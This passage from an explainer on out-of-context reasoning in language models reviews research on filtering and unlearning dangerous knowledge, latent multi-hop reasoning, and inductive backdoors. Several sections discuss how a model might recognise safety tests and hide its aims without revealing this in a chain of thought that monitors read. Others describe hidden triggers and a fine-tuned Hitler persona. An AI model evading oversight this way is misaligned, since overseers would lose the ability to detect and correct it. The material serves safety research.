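One commenter on the Forum post suggested removing a dangerous ability by deleting the training documents responsible for it and training the model again. To find those documents, developers would get the model to show the ability several times and then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output. The commenter expected this to be extremely expensive, since it would probably mean retraining a very large model more than once.

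Someone replied that unlearning, which means changing a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge, might take far fewer resources than removing individual passages from the training data. But developers can only use either method if they know what knowledge to look for. The same person also suggested leaving whole subjects out of the training data. Some facts would then be extremely hard for a model to work out, because humans only discovered them through long experiment. The original commenter agreed that this would probably work for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, at least until models approach the level of human researchers. Hacking knowledge would be harder to exclude, because developers would have to remove so much about secure programming and operating systems that users would miss the model's skills in those areas.

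Unlearning can fail to remove a fact that a model can deduce from others, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) illustrates with Mount Fuji. A model may no longer state that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but it can easily deduce this if it retains the facts that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. This inference is simpler than finding a city from hundreds of distances because the model holds both premises explicitly.

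Later experiments support the idea of removing whole subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tested them on biology questions, a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models trained on the remaining documents did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities did not suffer.

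O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the deleted subject. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. If text directly about the subject restores the knowledge this slowly, scattered hints would presumably restore even less, at least in a model of this size. But filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so the filter offers little protection if a model can search the web.

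A filter this broad removes most of the hints along with the facts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to the crossing-out that Evans described. They replaced medical words and phrases with a blank marker and left the rest of each document in place. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two medical exams. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, even though one might expect larger models to fill in the blanks better.

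In another version, the model could read the medical words but was not trained to predict them. Rathi and Radford cite "Connecting the Dots" when they note that a model might still learn something about these words from their context. Their results are consistent with this, since fine-tuning needed roughly four times as much text to restore the medical knowledge when the words had been blanked out as when they were visible.

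None of these studies planted clues to a particular deleted fact and checked whether the model could then state it. Rathi and Radford's experiment comes closest, but a model could fail a medical exam and still have inferred a few facts. Their largest model is also tiny by current standards.

If a fact is not fully deleted from the training data, a model that learns it from what remains can appear to have inferred it. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases in documents its developers had selected for being in English. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, after removing 500 facts from that text. Deleting every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton, did not remove all trace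 of it. A model doesn't need to infer where Einstein died if one sentence names him and the next says where "he" died. When the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of the facts, such as Einstein, the model could no longer give most of the facts in Persian, even those it had learned in English.

The commenter's doubts about hacking fit the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because anyone would be able to download the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore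 lowered the score by less than 10 percentage points, and the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3.

This is not evidence that the model rebuilt the deleted material from hints. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, including practice in hundreds of fields. A model that gets better at understanding and repairing software will also get better at finding flaws in it. Because K3.1 Pro started from K3, it probably also kept any hacking knowledge K3 had.

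Any filter also depends on recognising what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that catches 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it deletes is harmless. Developers can instead steer unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training and then delete those weights. This has worked even when they could identify only half of the harmful documents, because knowledge from the others tended to end up in the same weights. The method could therefore help with hints such as a table of distances, which nobody would label as harmful. But it might not catch them, because a hint may look much less like the dangerous material than an overlooked harmful document does.

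### Seeing through a test without writing anything down

The Forum commenter also pointed out that a capable model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge by reasoning at length in a chain of thought. The reply was that this should be easier to catch, because a second model that costs less to run could read the reasoning and stop it. This works only if the first model writes down the relevant reasoning.

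Treutlein and colleagues applied the same point to safety tests. Developers sometimes place a model in a staged situation where it could misbehave, or use a lie detector on it. The training data probably mentions such methods and explains how machine learning works, but it is unlikely to contain the exact tests. To pass them while hiding its aims, a model would have to combine this general knowledge and apply it to a situation it had never seen. If it could do so without a chain of thought, reading its written reasoning would reveal nothing suspicious.

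In the interview, Evans described a result that shows part of this ability. While answering open questions about itself, Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, guessed that it might be in a study of self-awareness in language models. The questions did not mention a study, and Evans saw such guesses often enough to doubt that they were luck. But the model wrote its guess down, and it may simply have recognised that the questions in the prompt did not look like ordinary requests.

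Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a related kind of inference in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of how invented chatbots behave, without any example conversations. They showed the models replies typical of one chatbot and tested whether the models could name it. GPT-4o could do this for at least one of the chatbots, but the smaller GPT-4o mini failed. To recognise a safety test, a model would similarly have to match the prompt to a description it had learned in training.

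A safety test may be much harder to recognise than a chatbot with an obvious quirk, and GPT-4o only had to give a name. Neither experiment shows a model changing its behaviour because of an inference it left out of its written reasoning.

### Concepts built on other concepts

Thane Ruthenis worried less about any single inference than about what could follow from it. He wrote in the comments that learning a pattern that simply combines two existing ones is not very exciting. But once the model represents the new pattern, further training can build the next one from it. Ruthenis imagined a tower of such concepts, none of them in the training data and each potentially more alien than the last. Nobody could judge whether they were safe or train them out of the model, because nobody would know what they were.

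Byrnes replied that language-model training always finds unstated patterns. A model picks up the feel of Victorian poetry, for example, and Byrnes would have said that this feel was present in the training data even if no document describes it. Ruthenis had already accepted that the process was nothing new and valued the paper for showing it so clearly. The objection therefore makes the paper less surprising, but the worry remains because it depends on how easily a model can build one new concept on another.

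One way to study this is to ask two-hop questions, which require using two facts in sequence. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. One document might name a fictional person's spouse, and another might give the spouse's birthplace. The models then had to say where the person's spouse was born. They could do this with a chain of thought, but did no better than chance without one. When both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt, the models could combine them without a chain of thought.

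The models could also sometimes answer without a chain of thought if one fact was invented and they knew the other from pretraining, though their average accuracy was only about 20%. The food question in the Locations task likewise combines a new fact about City 50337 with existing knowledge of France.

Ruthenis's tower requires a model to build one newly learned concept on another, which is the kind of combination that failed. GPT-3.5 also struggled to combine two learned functions, even after seeing examples of other combinations, which suggests that this is hard. But these experiments may underestimate how well models can combine concepts learned in pretraining. A fictional spouse who appears in only two facts may never become a concept that the model can use freely, whereas a real person appears in many contexts. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups like theirs can make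 models look less capable than they are.

Johnston and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained models on invented facts and on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. A model could use a fact as the first or second step of a new question only if it had trained on other two-hop questions that used the fact in the same step. Learning to answer two-hop questions also took about twice as much of the model's capacity as learning the single facts, as if the model had to store each fact twice. On this evidence, a model could build inferences on top of other inferences, but doing so would take a lot of training and capacity.

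Newer models are much better at reasoning without writing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested them on maths problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025). Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that would take a good secondary-school competitor three and a half minutes, without writing any steps. Greenblatt estimated that this length of time was doubling every nine months. (The human times are themselves estimates by a model.)

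Greenblatt then tested models on questions that chain facts together in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026). For example, a model had to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered about 10% of the two-fact questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions correctly. With four facts, every model was at or near chance.

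The models knew all of these facts from pretraining, so the results don't show that they can combine newly learned ones. The results also measure only how many steps a model can take as it answers. A model that built concepts on top of one another during training might need fewer steps, because it could store each finished concept instead of working it out again.

### From harmless facts to a persona

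In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models could already do out-of-context reasoning that mattered for safety, because the tasks they tested were simple and the models' results were unreliable. They expected the ability to improve with model size, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that a real safety problem would resemble one of their tasks. Other researchers had underestimated the ability before. When Evans informally asked a number of alignment researchers beforehand whether the experiments would work, they said no for most of the results.

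An experiment from late 2025 closely resembles the Locations task, with a person in place of the city. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and fitted many other people, and none gave Hitler's name. The model took on Hitler's persona and began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In another experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds behaved as if it were in the 19th century and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

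The model already knew who Hitler was from pretraining, so it did not rebuild any deleted knowledge. Fine-tuning seems to have activated an existing concept, as in Byrnes's account. But a filter that checked the documents one at a time would have had no reason to remove any of the 90 details. The inference also changed how the model behaved, while Treutlein and colleagues had worried about what a model might know.

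The same ability can also help people find out what a model has learned. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier of two options in questions about money and other decisions. The training data never described these choices as risky. When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk, it used words such as "bold", and models trained on cautious choices described themselves as cautious. Another model, trained to write insecure code, reported that its code was insecure. A developer who suspected a problem could therefore learn something by asking the model, without searching its training data.

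This depends on asking the right question, getting an honest answer, and the model's ability to put what it has learned into words. Some of the models in *Tell me about yourself* had a hidden trigger that changed their behaviour. They could sometimes report that they had a trigger, but by default they could not say what it was. Similarly, the model that had learned 1.75x in the Functions task predicted the function's outputs much better than it could define the function.
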